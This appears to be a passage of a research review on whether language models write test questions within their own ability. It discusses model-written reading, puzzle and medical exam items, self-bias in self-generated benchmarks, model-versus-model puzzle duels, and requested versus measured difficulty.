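| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 | 22 / 44 |

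Every solver did better on the generated questions in both tests, by a wide margin on DROP. But on CondaQA bundles, Llama did much worse on the generated version and Qwen slightly worse.

The generated CondaQA questions also ranked the models differently. GPT-4o went from last place to first, and Llama went from first to last on bundles. Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written tests can't yet replace human ones even for ranking, but this part of the evidence is weak. Each version of CondaQA had at most about 60 questions, so a ten-point gap is about six answers. When they repeated the test with a separate conversation for each passage, GPT-4o came second on the human questions, and Qwen went from last to first instead. Llama's large drop on bundles shrank to less than a point. On DROP questions, the five models ranked in the same order in both versions.

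The size of the DROP gap is doubtful too. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human questions in this comparison but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, so the human sample was unusually hard. Gill and colleagues ruled out a scoring error but did not find a full explanation. GPT-4o scored 84.8 on the generated questions, which would make them about as hard as DROP in general. The original crowd workers also had to write questions that BiDAF, an older question-answering program, got wrong, which helped them write harder ones. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its questions without this requirement.

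The comparison is also uneven because only the generated items had to pass the agreement check, which probably removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones. But wrong answer keys can't explain most of the models' failures on the human-written CondaQA questions, because people answered 91.9% of them correctly in an earlier study of the test.

The comparison gives fair evidence that GPT-4 Turbo, prompted mainly to follow the rules, wrote valid questions that were easier than the crowd workers'. Some of the ease may come from the prompting. Gill and colleagues suggest that breaking the writing into small steps, each with its own check, made the questions more valid but less difficult. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old, and some question sets that models wrote from source documents have been harder than the human-written originals.

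### GPT-4 Turbo on its own questions

The first row of the table is the useful evidence on whether a model's items lie within its own ability, since a comparison with human-written items can't show this. GPT-4 Turbo answered 79.7% of its own CondaQA questions correctly and scored 81.8 on its own DROP questions. This is close to a test in which the model answers its own questions in a fresh context and is graded against independently checked answers.

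Most of the questions the model wrote were within its competence, judging by one attempt at each. But it did nearly as well on the human-written CondaQA questions, so its success was not specific to its own items. It also got all four answers right on fewer than half of its own CondaQA bundles. Writing four versions of a passage was evidently easier for it than keeping track of what each one implied, the kind of gap that West and colleagues' paradox predicts.

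### Puzzles for a linguistics olympiad

The difficulty of reading questions is limited because the passage contains the answer. Linguistics olympiads, competitions for school pupils, set harder problems. A typical puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. The puzzle must contain everything needed to solve it.

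In *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, Majmudar and Filatova (2025) had GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, write 18 puzzles about Greek, Gujarati and Spanish. The prompts gave principles of good puzzle design and zero, one or four example puzzles. Six of the puzzles were valid. Seven needed knowledge the puzzle didn't supply, four asked for sentences whose translations were already in the puzzle, and one got Gujarati negation wrong.

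The valid items were simple. One by GPT-4o gives six short Spanish sentences, including those for "The cat sleeps", "The cats sleep" and "Some cats drink milk". The solver has to translate "The cat drinks milk" into Spanish by noticing that plural verbs end in *-n* and removing it from *beben* to get *bebe*. Three top performers from the North American competition solved it and called it suitable for beginners, though all three already knew some Spanish.

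The same three people tried two of the faulty puzzles and rated them much harder, which shows that even experts can mistake a defect for difficulty. They rated a Greek puzzle by o1 intermediate or advanced, and between them they answered only one of its questions correctly, because it couldn't be solved without knowing Greek. The questions in a Gujarati puzzle by GPT-4o only used sentences that the puzzle had already translated, yet two of the three rated it advanced, apparently because of the unfamiliar script. Of those two, one got everything right and the other got everything wrong. The third person didn't attempt it.

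The puzzles' low difficulty is fairly weak evidence of the models' limits. All the examples the models were given came from the competition's easiest level, so a model that imitated them faithfully would write easy puzzles. When solving existing puzzles about word structure, o1 scored 89% at that level and 49% at the hardest, so it could handle harder material than it was shown. The experts also tried only one of the six valid puzzles, and Majmudar and Filatova judged the rest to be easy without a formal measure. The high failure rate is stronger evidence of the models' limits, since even their puzzles for beginners were usually faulty.

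### The same exam for students

Medical schools constantly need new multiple-choice questions, and several have put model-written and teacher-written items in the same test. Researchers usually report two figures for each item. The difficulty index is the same as item facility, so a higher number means an easier item. The discrimination index measures how much better strong examinees do on the item than weak ones, often as the correlation between answering it correctly and the score on the rest of the test. A value of about 0.3 is respectable. A negative value means weaker examinees did better, which is often a sign of a wrong answer key or misleading wording.

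Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues report the largest gap in difficulty in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). They gave 145 second-year students in Bonn 20 neurophysiology items written by GPT-4o and 20 written by a faculty member on the same topics. A specialist checked the model's items for accuracy and changed nothing. Students answered 77% of the model's items correctly, compared with 48% of the teacher's.

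A Cologne study that included two of the Bonn researchers found almost no difference. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) gave 82 students and 46 doctors 24 items of each kind on medical imaging and radiotherapy. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. Examinees couldn't tell which items a model had written. Both studies used GPT-4o, so the model alone can't explain why the gap was 29 points in Bonn and two in Cologne. One possible reason is that a single teacher wrote all the human items in Bonn, and they were hard by the usual standards of such exams. Another may be that the Cologne team selected and corrected the model's items, while the Bonn team used them unedited.

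Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, generated items with ChatGPT-5.1 and had educators edit every one. This was the most recent model in this group of studies. The 73 doctors in Singapore who took the test averaged 19.1 out of 30 on these items and 21.1 on the educators' own. These particular 30 items were clearly harder, but difficulty varied so much from item to item that the difference in average difficulty was not statistically significant when the item was the unit of comparison.

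*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) tested 159 students in Australia with 25 items written by Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot based on GPT-4, and 25 written by a paediatrician. Copilot's items were somewhat easier, but the difference was not significant. Its wrong options were also less tempting. Of its 100 distractors, 47 were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students, compared with 35 of the paediatrician's.

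| Study | Correct, model items | Correct, human items | Discrimination, model items | Discrimination, human items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laupichler and colleagues | 77% | 48% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Linde and colleagues | 67% | 65% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Sze and colleagues | 64% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Knight and colleagues | 66% | 59% | 0.19 | 0.29 |

*Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (2025) found only small differences. Test-takers answered 70% of model-written items correctly and 64% of human-written ones, and discrimination was 0.24 for the model-written items and 0.28 for the human-written ones. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (2026) tried to pool earlier studies, but found only two that compared the discrimination of ChatGPT 3.5 items with that of human-written ones, and the combined result was too uncertain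 to favour either.

Linde and colleagues' null result comes from only 24 items of each kind, too few to establish that the two kinds are equally hard. Given the spread they report, model-written items could be anywhere from about 10 points harder to 15 points easier than human-written ones. Model-written items were easier in four of the five studies and harder in the Singapore study, and only the Bonn study found a large gap.

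The discrimination figures slightly favor the human-written items, which did better in four of the five studies, though by only 0.01 in Bonn. The Singapore result matters most because the model-written items there were both harder and worse at separating strong doctors from weak ones. Six of the 30 model-written items had negative discrimination, compared with three of the educators' items. At least some of the extra difficulty may therefore have come from confusing options or doubtful answer keys, even though experts had edited the items.

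These exams measure difficulty for people, and a question that half of a second-year class gets wrong may be trivial for the model that wrote it. The exams are evidence about whether models write easier exams than teachers do, but their results conflict.

### Models' scores on their own tests

Studies of self-bias test whether a model does better than other models on a test it wrote. They can detect only an advantage specific to the model that wrote the test. This advantage could arise because the model chose questions that suit it, because the wording is familiar to it, or because it made the same errors in the answer key and in its answers.

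Yuan and colleagues separated these three sources by changing one part of a test at a time. To measure the effect of wording, they had a model rephrase the questions in a human-written test and kept the human answer key. To measure the effect of question choice, they took the model's own questions, had o3-mini rephrase them to remove the model's style, and used o3-mini's answer key. To measure the effect of wrong keys, they kept the human questions and had the model write the answers.

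| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Total self-bias, measured separately | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so they presumably overlap. Wrong keys have such a large effect because they penalise every test-taker except the model that made the mistake. Suppose two models can each answer the same 88 of 100 questions, and one of them writes the answer key. If it repeats its 12 mistakes when it takes the test, it scores 100. The other model scores 88, or slightly more if it happens to make some of the same mistakes, so the model that wrote the key leads by up to 12 points.

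The choice of questions is the part most relevant to the claim that models write what they can solve, and it is small. If the reference models average 60% on a mathematics test, an advantage of 0.025 adds about 1.5 percentage points to the score of the model that wrote it. This is evidence against the idea that each model writes questions suited to its own particular strengths, but all of them may still write questions that any good model can answer.

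Yuan and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Letting each writer revise its answer keys after seeing other models' answers raised the share of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and reduced self-bias in mathematics from about 0.12 to 0.11. Pooling questions from several writers worked far better. Together with the other repairs, it reduced this bias to about 0.02, because each writer's errors then affected only a fraction of the test.

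Translation tests remove one source of error because they have no answer key to get wrong. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the passages into English. An independent program scored the translations, and the researchers compared each model's rank on its own passages with its rank on the others'. On average, each model placed 0.09 to 0.24 ranks higher on its own passages. When the model that wrote the passages also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 ranks, and each model ranked itself first.

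Some prompts asked for a passage alone, and others asked for a passage together with its translation, which is in effect an item with its key. The passages that came with a translation were easier to translate well. On Bemba, Gemini's average error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 and GPT-4.1's from 5.33 to 4.76. Xu and colleagues infer that a model that has to supply the translation avoids passages it can't translate. The key limit predicts this, but writing a translation alongside may also have made the passages more coherent. Gemini, which had the largest drop, often repeated itself in these languages.

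Even when the models wrote only the passages, each still had an advantage on its own. Xu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to how each model writes in a language it handles poorly. About 22% of Gemini's passages contained heavy repetition, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's, and a model translated its own garbled text better than the other models did. Selecting the most varied passages reduced the advantage for all three models.

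In a separate experiment with chatbot-style prompts, where the model that wrote the prompts also did the judging, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-preference in English but clear self-preference in Bemba. GPT-4.1 favoured itself about equally in both languages, so poor command of a language can't be the whole explanation. The advantage also doesn't seem to extend to related models, since solvers in puzzle duels did no better on puzzles written by other models from their own lab.

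## Contests in which models write problems for each other

If a model isn't rewarded for writing hard items, the easy ones it writes are weak evidence of its limits. A contest provides that reward because the writer scores only when its opponent fails. Mathematicians in Renaissance Italy settled rivalries with such contests. Xu and colleagues describe one from 1535 in their MathDuels paper, in which Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each left thirty problems with a notary for the other to solve. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of his.

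### The rules of a puzzle duel

In The Token Games, Henniger and Poesia had 18 models duel in pairs. Every model met every other model six times, which makes 918 duels, and each duel lasted 14 rounds. The two models took turns as writer and solver. A round goes like this:

1. The writer produces a puzzle in the form of a Python function, together with one input that it believes makes the function return true.
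2. A program runs the function on that input. If the result is anything other than true, the opponent gets a point and the round ends.
3. Otherwise the opponent sees the function, but not the writer's answer or explanation, and gives an input of its own. Any input that makes the function return true counts as a solution.
4. If the opponent fails, the writer gets a point. If the opponent succeeds, nobody does.

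The instructions tell the writer to make the puzzle as hard as it can and warn that a wrong answer loses a point. Before each new puzzle, the writer sees the duel's earlier puzzles and their results. Under this scoring, the writer loses nothing by writing a safe, easy puzzle. A risky one is worth writing only if the writer is more likely to beat the opponent than to get its own answer wrong, so a model that writes easy puzzles may simply be cautious.

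### How often the writers won

The models wrote 12,852 puzzles, 714 each. Opponents solved 55.6% of them. In another 28.2%, the writer's own answer was wrong, and only 16.3% won a point for the writer. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column gives the share of a writer's valid puzzles that it could solve again in a fresh session.

| Model | Solved, of valid puzzles received | Own answer wrong | Opponent solved it | Won as writer | Re-solved cold |
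|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 33.5% | 60.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 52.1% | 38.2% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 10.5% | 55.7% | 33.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 2.4% | 84.3% | 13.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 51.8% | 36.6% | 11.6% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.9% | 54.2% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
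| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 95.0% | 1.8% | 98.7% |
| All 18 models | 77.4% | 28.2% | 55.6% | 16.3% | 90.0% |

Models failed as writers in two opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 nearly always knew the answers to their own puzzles, but their opponents usually found the answers too. Gemini 3 Flash got its own answer wrong in more than half of its rounds. GPT-5.4 was the only model that won most of its rounds as writer.

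Good solvers tended to be good writers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. But solving ability can't be the only thing that makes a good writer, because some models that solve about equally well write very differently. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each solved about 88% of the valid puzzles they received, yet Opus won more than twice as often as Sonnet when writing. In MathDuels, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same rating as solvers, 1950 and 1944, but as writers Gemini came fourth of 19 and Grok came last.

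Many of the wins didn't require a very hard puzzle. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the tournament, and Qwen3 Coder together accounted for 36% of solvers' failures. The two best solvers, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, failed only 17 of the 949 valid puzzles they received. So even when rewarded for difficulty, the models wrote very few puzzles that the strongest of them couldn't solve.

Writers became more ambitious during a duel. They won 12.7% of first rounds and 19.0% of fourteenth rounds, while the share of wrong answers to their own puzzles rose from 22.5% to 27.7%. In an earlier, smaller version of the tournament, with ten models and ten rounds, Henniger and Poesia gave the valid puzzles to solvers outside the duels. One of them, GPT-5 mini, solved 86.8% of first-round puzzles and 77.4% of tenth-round puzzles, so the puzzles had become harder. Difficulty blindness predicts that feedback will help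 writers make harder puzzles, though the writers could also have borrowed ideas from their opponents' puzzles.

### A puzzle that failed and a puzzle that worked

DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a five-line puzzle based on RSA, the encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. The solver had to find a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. DeepSeek had evidently started from the answer, 123,456, and worked out the remainder itself, but the correct remainder is 995,348. The program rejected the answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got a point without having to do anything.

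DeepSeek's puzzle was valid, but its answer key was wrong. The number 1,022,117 is the product of the primes 1,009 and 1,013, and with those primes every possible remainder has exactly one answer below 1,022,117. A puzzle by Grok 4.20 had no solution in Python. It asked for a number that equals zero and gives a negative result when 1 is divided by it. Grok's answer was negative zero, which exists in standard computer arithmetic, but Python gives an error when dividing by any kind of zero. The tournament counts both cases as wrong answers because its rules test only the writer's answer and don't distinguish a valid problem with a wrong key from a problem with no solution. The published totals don't show how many of the 3,621 rejected puzzles were of each kind.

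Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short puzzle that succeeded against GPT-4o. The puzzle is a function that accepts only text made entirely of letters, runs it as Python code, and returns true if the result is the same text. Programs that reproduce their own text, called quines, normally need quotation marks and other symbols, which this puzzle forbids. The answer is the single letter x. The function stores its input in a variable named x, so running "x" as code returns that variable's contents, which are also "x".

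GPT-4o answered "validnamehere", followed by a string of nonsense. Python has no variable of that name, so the code failed. The puzzle doesn't require heavy calculation, and anyone who sees the trick can confirm it in a moment. An examiner would like this sort of difficulty, but a stronger solver might have seen the trick at once.

### Hiding an answer without a computer

Ciphers and hash functions should let a writer set problems that it couldn't solve itself, because they are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters that gives no practical clue to the original. The writer would pick a secret word, put its hash in the puzzle and ask for the word.

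But the writer still has to do the forward calculation. A computer does it in far less than a second, but these models had to write the puzzle without running code, and a SHA-256 hash takes thousands of small operations, all of which must be correct. In the earlier tournament, GPT-5.2 built a puzzle around the phrase "hard-to-guess-42" and made up the hexadecimal numbers the puzzle depended on. GPT-5.2 got its own answer wrong in 88 of 90 rounds. DeepSeek's RSA puzzle failed for the same reason, though its calculation was much smaller.

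Claude Opus 4.8 partly got around this in a puzzle about numbers that are both square and triangular. It gave its answer as a Python expression and left the arithmetic to the program that checked it. The same method doesn't work for a hash inside the puzzle, because the expression would show the solver how to produce the hash.

Another way to avoid the calculation is to recall a result someone else has worked out. GPT-5.5 took a published test example for a password-hashing method, scrambled the password with a letter-substitution cipher and stored it in the exponents of a number more than 3,000 digits long. Sonnet 4.6 decoded the password, recognised the example and rebuilt the number. GPT-5.5 also wrote 27 puzzles based on elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics used in encryption. One was mathematically sound but failed because GPT-5.5 got one digit wrong when recalling a 64-digit constant.

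Some planted answers worked. GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in six simple-looking lines, and Grok 4.20 couldn't find the intended factor, the 39-digit prime 2¹²⁷ − 1. But a problem whose planted answer is correct may also have a much simpler answer. DeepSeek asked for a number that a certain encryption rule leaves unchanged, expecting 233,341,700,023. GPT-5.5 answered 1, which is also correct because 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1.

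Language models can therefore use planting in principle, but they do it rather unreliably without tools. A model that could run code would get the answer keys right, and these puzzles could then become much harder.

### Can the writers solve their own puzzles?

The last column of the table shows the cold re-solves, in which each model got one attempt at each of its own puzzles. They are the most direct test available of whether models write within their competence, because a program had already confirmed that each puzzle had a solution. The models solved 90.0% of their puzzles overall, and the lowest rate among the 18 was DeepSeek's 77.4%.

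Most of the puzzles that beat an opponent were still within the writer's own ability. In the published counts, writers re-solved about 94% of the puzzles that their opponents solved and about 77% of those that their opponents failed. So when a puzzle defeated an opponent, the usual reason was that the opponent was the weaker solver or happened to fail that time, rather than that the writer had set a puzzle it couldn't solve itself.

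Both the opponent and, on the second try, the writer failed to solve about 480 puzzles. GPT-5.4 wrote 99 of these. They are the best candidates for items beyond the writer's own ability, though with one attempt each, some of the failures must be ordinary mistakes.

The test leaves out the 28.2% of puzzles whose writers gave a wrong answer, and those may well include the hardest ones. If every rejected puzzle was in fact valid but too hard for its writer, the models would have re-solved about 65% of all the puzzles they wrote, which is still a majority. The assumption matters a great deal for individual models. Gemini 3 Flash re-solved 86% of its valid puzzles but only 42% of all the puzzles it wrote, so whether it writes within its competence depends on whether one counts all its puzzles or only those that passed the check.

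### Who has to know the answer

Other contests have used different rules about the answer, with very different results. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) made the writer prove that it could solve its own question. In its game MathQuiz, a program picks a whole number up to 1,000, and the writer composes a question with that number as the answer. The writer then has to solve the question without being shown the number.

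In MathQuiz, given the answer 439, Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6 and remainder 5 when divided by 7. The problem passed the check, and Llama 3.1 405B failed to solve it in several attempts. Solvers rarely failed, giving a wrong answer in fewer than 10% of games across the 13 models. In another game, the writer had to build a locked-down Python environment and then break out of it, and the models escaped less than 2% of the time. Because rules like these accept only items the writer can solve, the easy items in MathQuiz don't show that the models were unable to write harder ones.

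In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models wrote short programs and multiple-choice questions about what each program would print. Running the program shows the correct answer, so the model that wrote the question doesn't need to know it. But the prompt promised that model a point for answering its own question correctly.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 began with questions that were too easy for themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku began with questions they couldn't answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never wrote a question that it got right more than 55% of the time. The key limit predicts something like this, because once a program supplies the answer keys, even a weak model can produce valid questions beyond its own ability. It doesn't explain why the first three models began with easy questions, since they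 were given answer keys too.

Most of the models later moved towards writing difficult questions that they could still answer. Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 also wrote questions that were increasingly hard for their rivals. When Gould and colleagues kept only the questions that the writer itself answered well, four of the five remaining writers did better against their rivals on their own questions than on anyone else's. This is partly an effect of the filter, since keeping only the questions a model answered well is bound to raise its score on them.

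Wrong answer keys in MathDuels also show that a model can pose a problem and get the answer wrong. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This amounts to choosing hours on a clock face so that any two are at least three hours apart. Kimi gave 199 as the answer, but the correct answer is 98, which most of the other models found. Kimi would have lost the round under the rules of The Token Games. In MathDuels, a separate model checks the answers and replaces wrong keys, so the problem stayed in the test.

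### The same model with less time to think

Comparisons between models can't show that being worse at solving problems makes a model write easier ones, because models differ in many other ways. Two models competed in The Token Games both at their usual setting and at a low setting that makes them think less before answering, with the same instructions.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, low | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7, low |
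|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, of valid puzzles received | 97.6% | 89.3% | 92.0% | 85.5% |
| Own answer wrong | 9.7% | 66.4% | 4.9% | 17.5% |
| Own valid puzzles solved by three outside models | 34% | 58% | 81% | 82% |

Less thinking mainly made the answer keys less accurate. Opus 4.7's valid puzzles were just as hard as before, but it got its own answer wrong more than three times as often. GPT-5.5 went from one wrong answer in ten puzzles to two in three, so it clearly hadn't made its puzzles easy enough to solve with less thinking. Its puzzles that passed the check were easier, probably because the check had removed the harder ones. GPT-5.5 seems to have kept attempting difficult puzzles, while the key limit and selection together left only the easier ones.

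Four models in MathDuels also took part at both high and low thinking settings, and all four got lower ratings for both writing and solving problems at the low setting. Less thinking also means less time spent designing the problem, so neither contest completely isolates solving ability. Comparing the same model at two settings is still better evidence than a correlation across 18 different models.

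### Wins that have little to do with difficulty

The writer sometimes wins a point in a duel even though the solver found the answer. Opus 4.8 once worked out the exact quine that Gemini had in mind but lost the round because it put the quine inside formatting marks. In the earlier tournament, GPT-5 mini wrote interesting puzzles but sometimes gave away the expected answer in the comments, which suggests a poor grasp of competition more than an inability to write hard problems. Haiku may have written its long run of easy puzzles out of caution, since a draw carries no penalty. Testing this would require running the same duels without the penalty for a wrong answer.

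The contests also include no human writers, so they can't show that people would have written harder puzzles under the same rules. And a puzzle that a program can check is an unusual kind of test item.

Newer models may do better. Writers gave wrong answers to 39.8% of their own puzzles in the earlier tournament and 28.2% in the later one, and the share of rounds they won rose from 12.3% to 16.3%. Part of the change comes from the later tournament's different set of models and longer duels. In MathDuels, 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were missed by at least one of the previous three best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems by other writers. The newest models in the tournament duels are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have since released stronger ones.

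### Aiming between two solvers

A duel rewards the hardest puzzle that a writer can answer, whereas a writer in ASK-E must judge difficulty precisely, because it succeeds only if exactly one of two solvers gets its question right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five writers that Pratt and colleagues tested, succeeded in 44.9% of sessions across 190 pairs of solvers.

In one session, Gemini wrote problems for a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion. It first asked for the remainder when 2023²⁰²³ is divided by 100, and then for the tenth term of a sequence. Both solvers answered both questions correctly. Next it asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C never have an A directly followed by a B. Qwen gave the right answer, 2,584, and Ministral said 1,393. Both solved the fourth question, which was about dice. For its final question, Gemini repeated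 the string problem with six-letter strings of A, B, C and D. Qwen correctly answered 2,911, and Ministral answered 2,397.

The four trial questions make a big difference. In a separate test, Gemini wrote 50 questions without first trying any questions on the solvers, and Pratt and colleagues then tried each one on all 190 pairs. Only 16.3% of the results were successes, and in 81.7% both solvers answered correctly, even though many solvers were small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Gemini can write considerably harder questions, but evidently doesn't until it gets results showing that easy ones have failed. This is some of the clearest evidence that the default difficulty is low.

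Weaker writers barely adjusted to what they saw, and wrote questions of about the same difficulty for strong and weak pairs of solvers. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to stay too close to a middling difficulty, writing questions that were too easy for strong pairs and too hard for weak ones.

Some successes must be luck, because two equal solvers will often split on a question by chance. Pratt and colleagues reply that the weaker solver was the one to answer correctly in only 75 of Gemini's 853 successes, or 8.8%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they define the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers to the pair's ten questions. Questions that both or neither got right don't affect which solver has fewer, so the "weaker" solver is always the one that won fewer of the splits. If a pair split five times purely by chance, that solver would win about 31% of the splits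 on average, rather than half. The observed 8.8% is well below that, so most of the successes probably do reflect a real gap between the solvers.

The correct answer in ASK-E also comes from a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a session counts only if its three attempts agree. Those attempts can share a mistake, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best writer. Pratt and colleagues therefore marked every session again with Claude Opus 5. No writer's success rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points, and the writers' ranking stayed the same. Two strong models could still make the same error, but there is no sign that the choice of marker explains the results.

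Their larger inference, that a model which consistently places questions at a given level must have ability beyond that level, is harder to accept. The session with the letter strings suggests an easier method, in which the writer notices which trial question split the two solvers and asks it again with new numbers. The prompt even allows the writer to reuse a trial question unchanged, which it could do without being able to solve the question.

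SKATE also contains a counterexample. Four weaker models wrote questions before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 joined the game, and those questions reliably separated the two newcomers. The weaker models weren't aiming at that gap, and a program supplied the answer keys, so the case doesn't bear on the claim about deliberate aim. But it shows that a useful question needn't come from a better solver. A direct test of the inference would measure how well a weak writer's questions separate pairs of solvers that are both stronger than the writer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results can't provide that test, because it is probably stronger than all 20 solvers.

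### Practice at asking

If writing good questions takes the same skills as answering them, practice at writing them should make a model better at answering. Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B three times, for 200 steps each, with 12 small solvers. The reward was 1 for a question that only one solver in the pair answered correctly, 0.2 for one that was too easy and −0.2 for one that was too hard. Rewarding easy questions over hard ones helped, possibly because unclear questions tend to be counted as too hard.

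The model's questions split the pair more and more often in all three runs, but its own accuracy rose by only about 0.8 percentage points, averaged over 550 competition problems from four sets. On the largest set, with 400 problems, the gains in the three runs were 1.4 points, 1.6 points and practically zero.

During training, a single answer from the model itself served as the correct one, so the model could earn a full reward for a question it got wrong if one of the two solvers made the same mistake. This makes the small gain more notable, but the gain may not have come from learning to judge difficulty. The prompt also required the model to write a full solution to every question it drafted, and a comparison with the untrained model can't separate the benefit of writing questions from the benefit of the extra practice in solving them.

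## Requested difficulty against measured difficulty

In ASK-E, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed its questions better after seeing how the solvers did on trial questions. A developer usually gives the writer no such results and just asks for a hard item. To find out whether asking works, researchers request items at several difficulty levels, have a group of solvers attempt them, and correlate the requested level with the share of solvers that fail. A correlation of 1 means requesting a higher level always produced a harder item, and 0 means the request made no consistent difference. Most of these studies use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the items.

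Requested and measured difficulty can correlate highly even when every item is easy, because the writer may only have put easy items in the right order. The average difficulty should therefore be measured separately. Broken items also distort the result, so *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) counts failures only on items that a separate checking agent has validated.

Measured difficulty also depends on the solvers, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) stresses, yet researchers sometimes mix human and model results under one name. For example, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes six question sets as having "human-grounded" difficulty labels, but the labels for three of them come from language models' scores.

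### Ten levels on request

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared requested difficulty with measured difficulty while building BenchMaker, a program that writes multiple-choice tests from a short description of the ability to be tested. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the items. The prompt defined ten levels of difficulty. Level 1 was for the first years of primary school, level 4 for high school, level 7 for PhD students, and level 10 for the best humans or beyond. Twelve models, most with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then attempted the items, and their average error rate served as the measured difficulty.

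The correlation between requested and measured difficulty was 0.109 for mathematics, 0.047 for common sense and 0.021 for language understanding. If the relation is linear, a correlation of 0.021 means a level-10 item ranked on average only about two percentiles above a level-1 item. The human difficulty labels in MATH, the human-written benchmark used for comparison, did little better than the writer did in mathematics, correlating at only 0.143 with the same models' errors. So the writer's low correlation in mathematics may be partly because the solvers' failures are hard for anyone to predict.

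GPT-4o mini was no better at recognising difficulty in finished items. Its ratings of the language-understanding items it had written correlated at 0.089 with their measured difficulty. Yuan and colleagues then had it answer each item several times and counted how often its answer disagreed with the key. This disagreement rate was a much better guide to difficulty than its ratings, correlating at 0.415 with the other models' errors.

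Wrong keys probably account for some of that correlation, since a miskeyed item makes the writer and the 12 solvers all look wrong, but they are unlikely to account for most of it. On mathematics items whose keys had gone through BenchMaker's repairs, the disagreement rate still correlated with measured difficulty at 0.403, compared with 0.175 for the requested level.

### Feeding the hard items back

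BenchMaker uses the disagreement rates to raise difficulty. It ranks items by these rates, with a penalty for those it has already used often, and takes the top 16. It then picks eight of these at random as examples and prompts the writer model for a harder item. The writer model also lists strategies for each difficulty level in advance, such as requiring more reasoning steps, and the program gradually introduces the harder strategies. The table tracks the mathematics items through these stages. The quality score is a judge model's rating of whether items are clear and have correct answer keys, scaled so that the human benchmark scores 1.

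| Mathematics items | Quality score | Error rate on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written benchmark | 1.00 | 0.752 |
| Requested levels, keys unrepaired | 0.62 | 0.628 |
| Keys repaired | 1.02 | 0.515 |
| Hard items fed back | 0.99 | 0.683 |
| Strategies added | 0.93 | 0.768 |

Correcting the answer keys made the test look easier, because wrong keys had caused some of the earlier measured difficulty. Feedback and strategies then raised the error rate to slightly above that of the human benchmark. But a solver that guesses among four options is wrong 75% of the time, so the 12 models did no better on average than guessing on either test. The items were evidently too hard for a group of mostly small models. The experiment can't show whether a strong model, or GPT-4o mini itself, would fail them.

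This result also can't show whether a better writer would have helped, because solvers that are already guessing can't do much worse on harder items. With GPT-4o as the writer, the error rate was 0.779, almost the same as with the smaller model. Removing the answer options raised it to 0.865.

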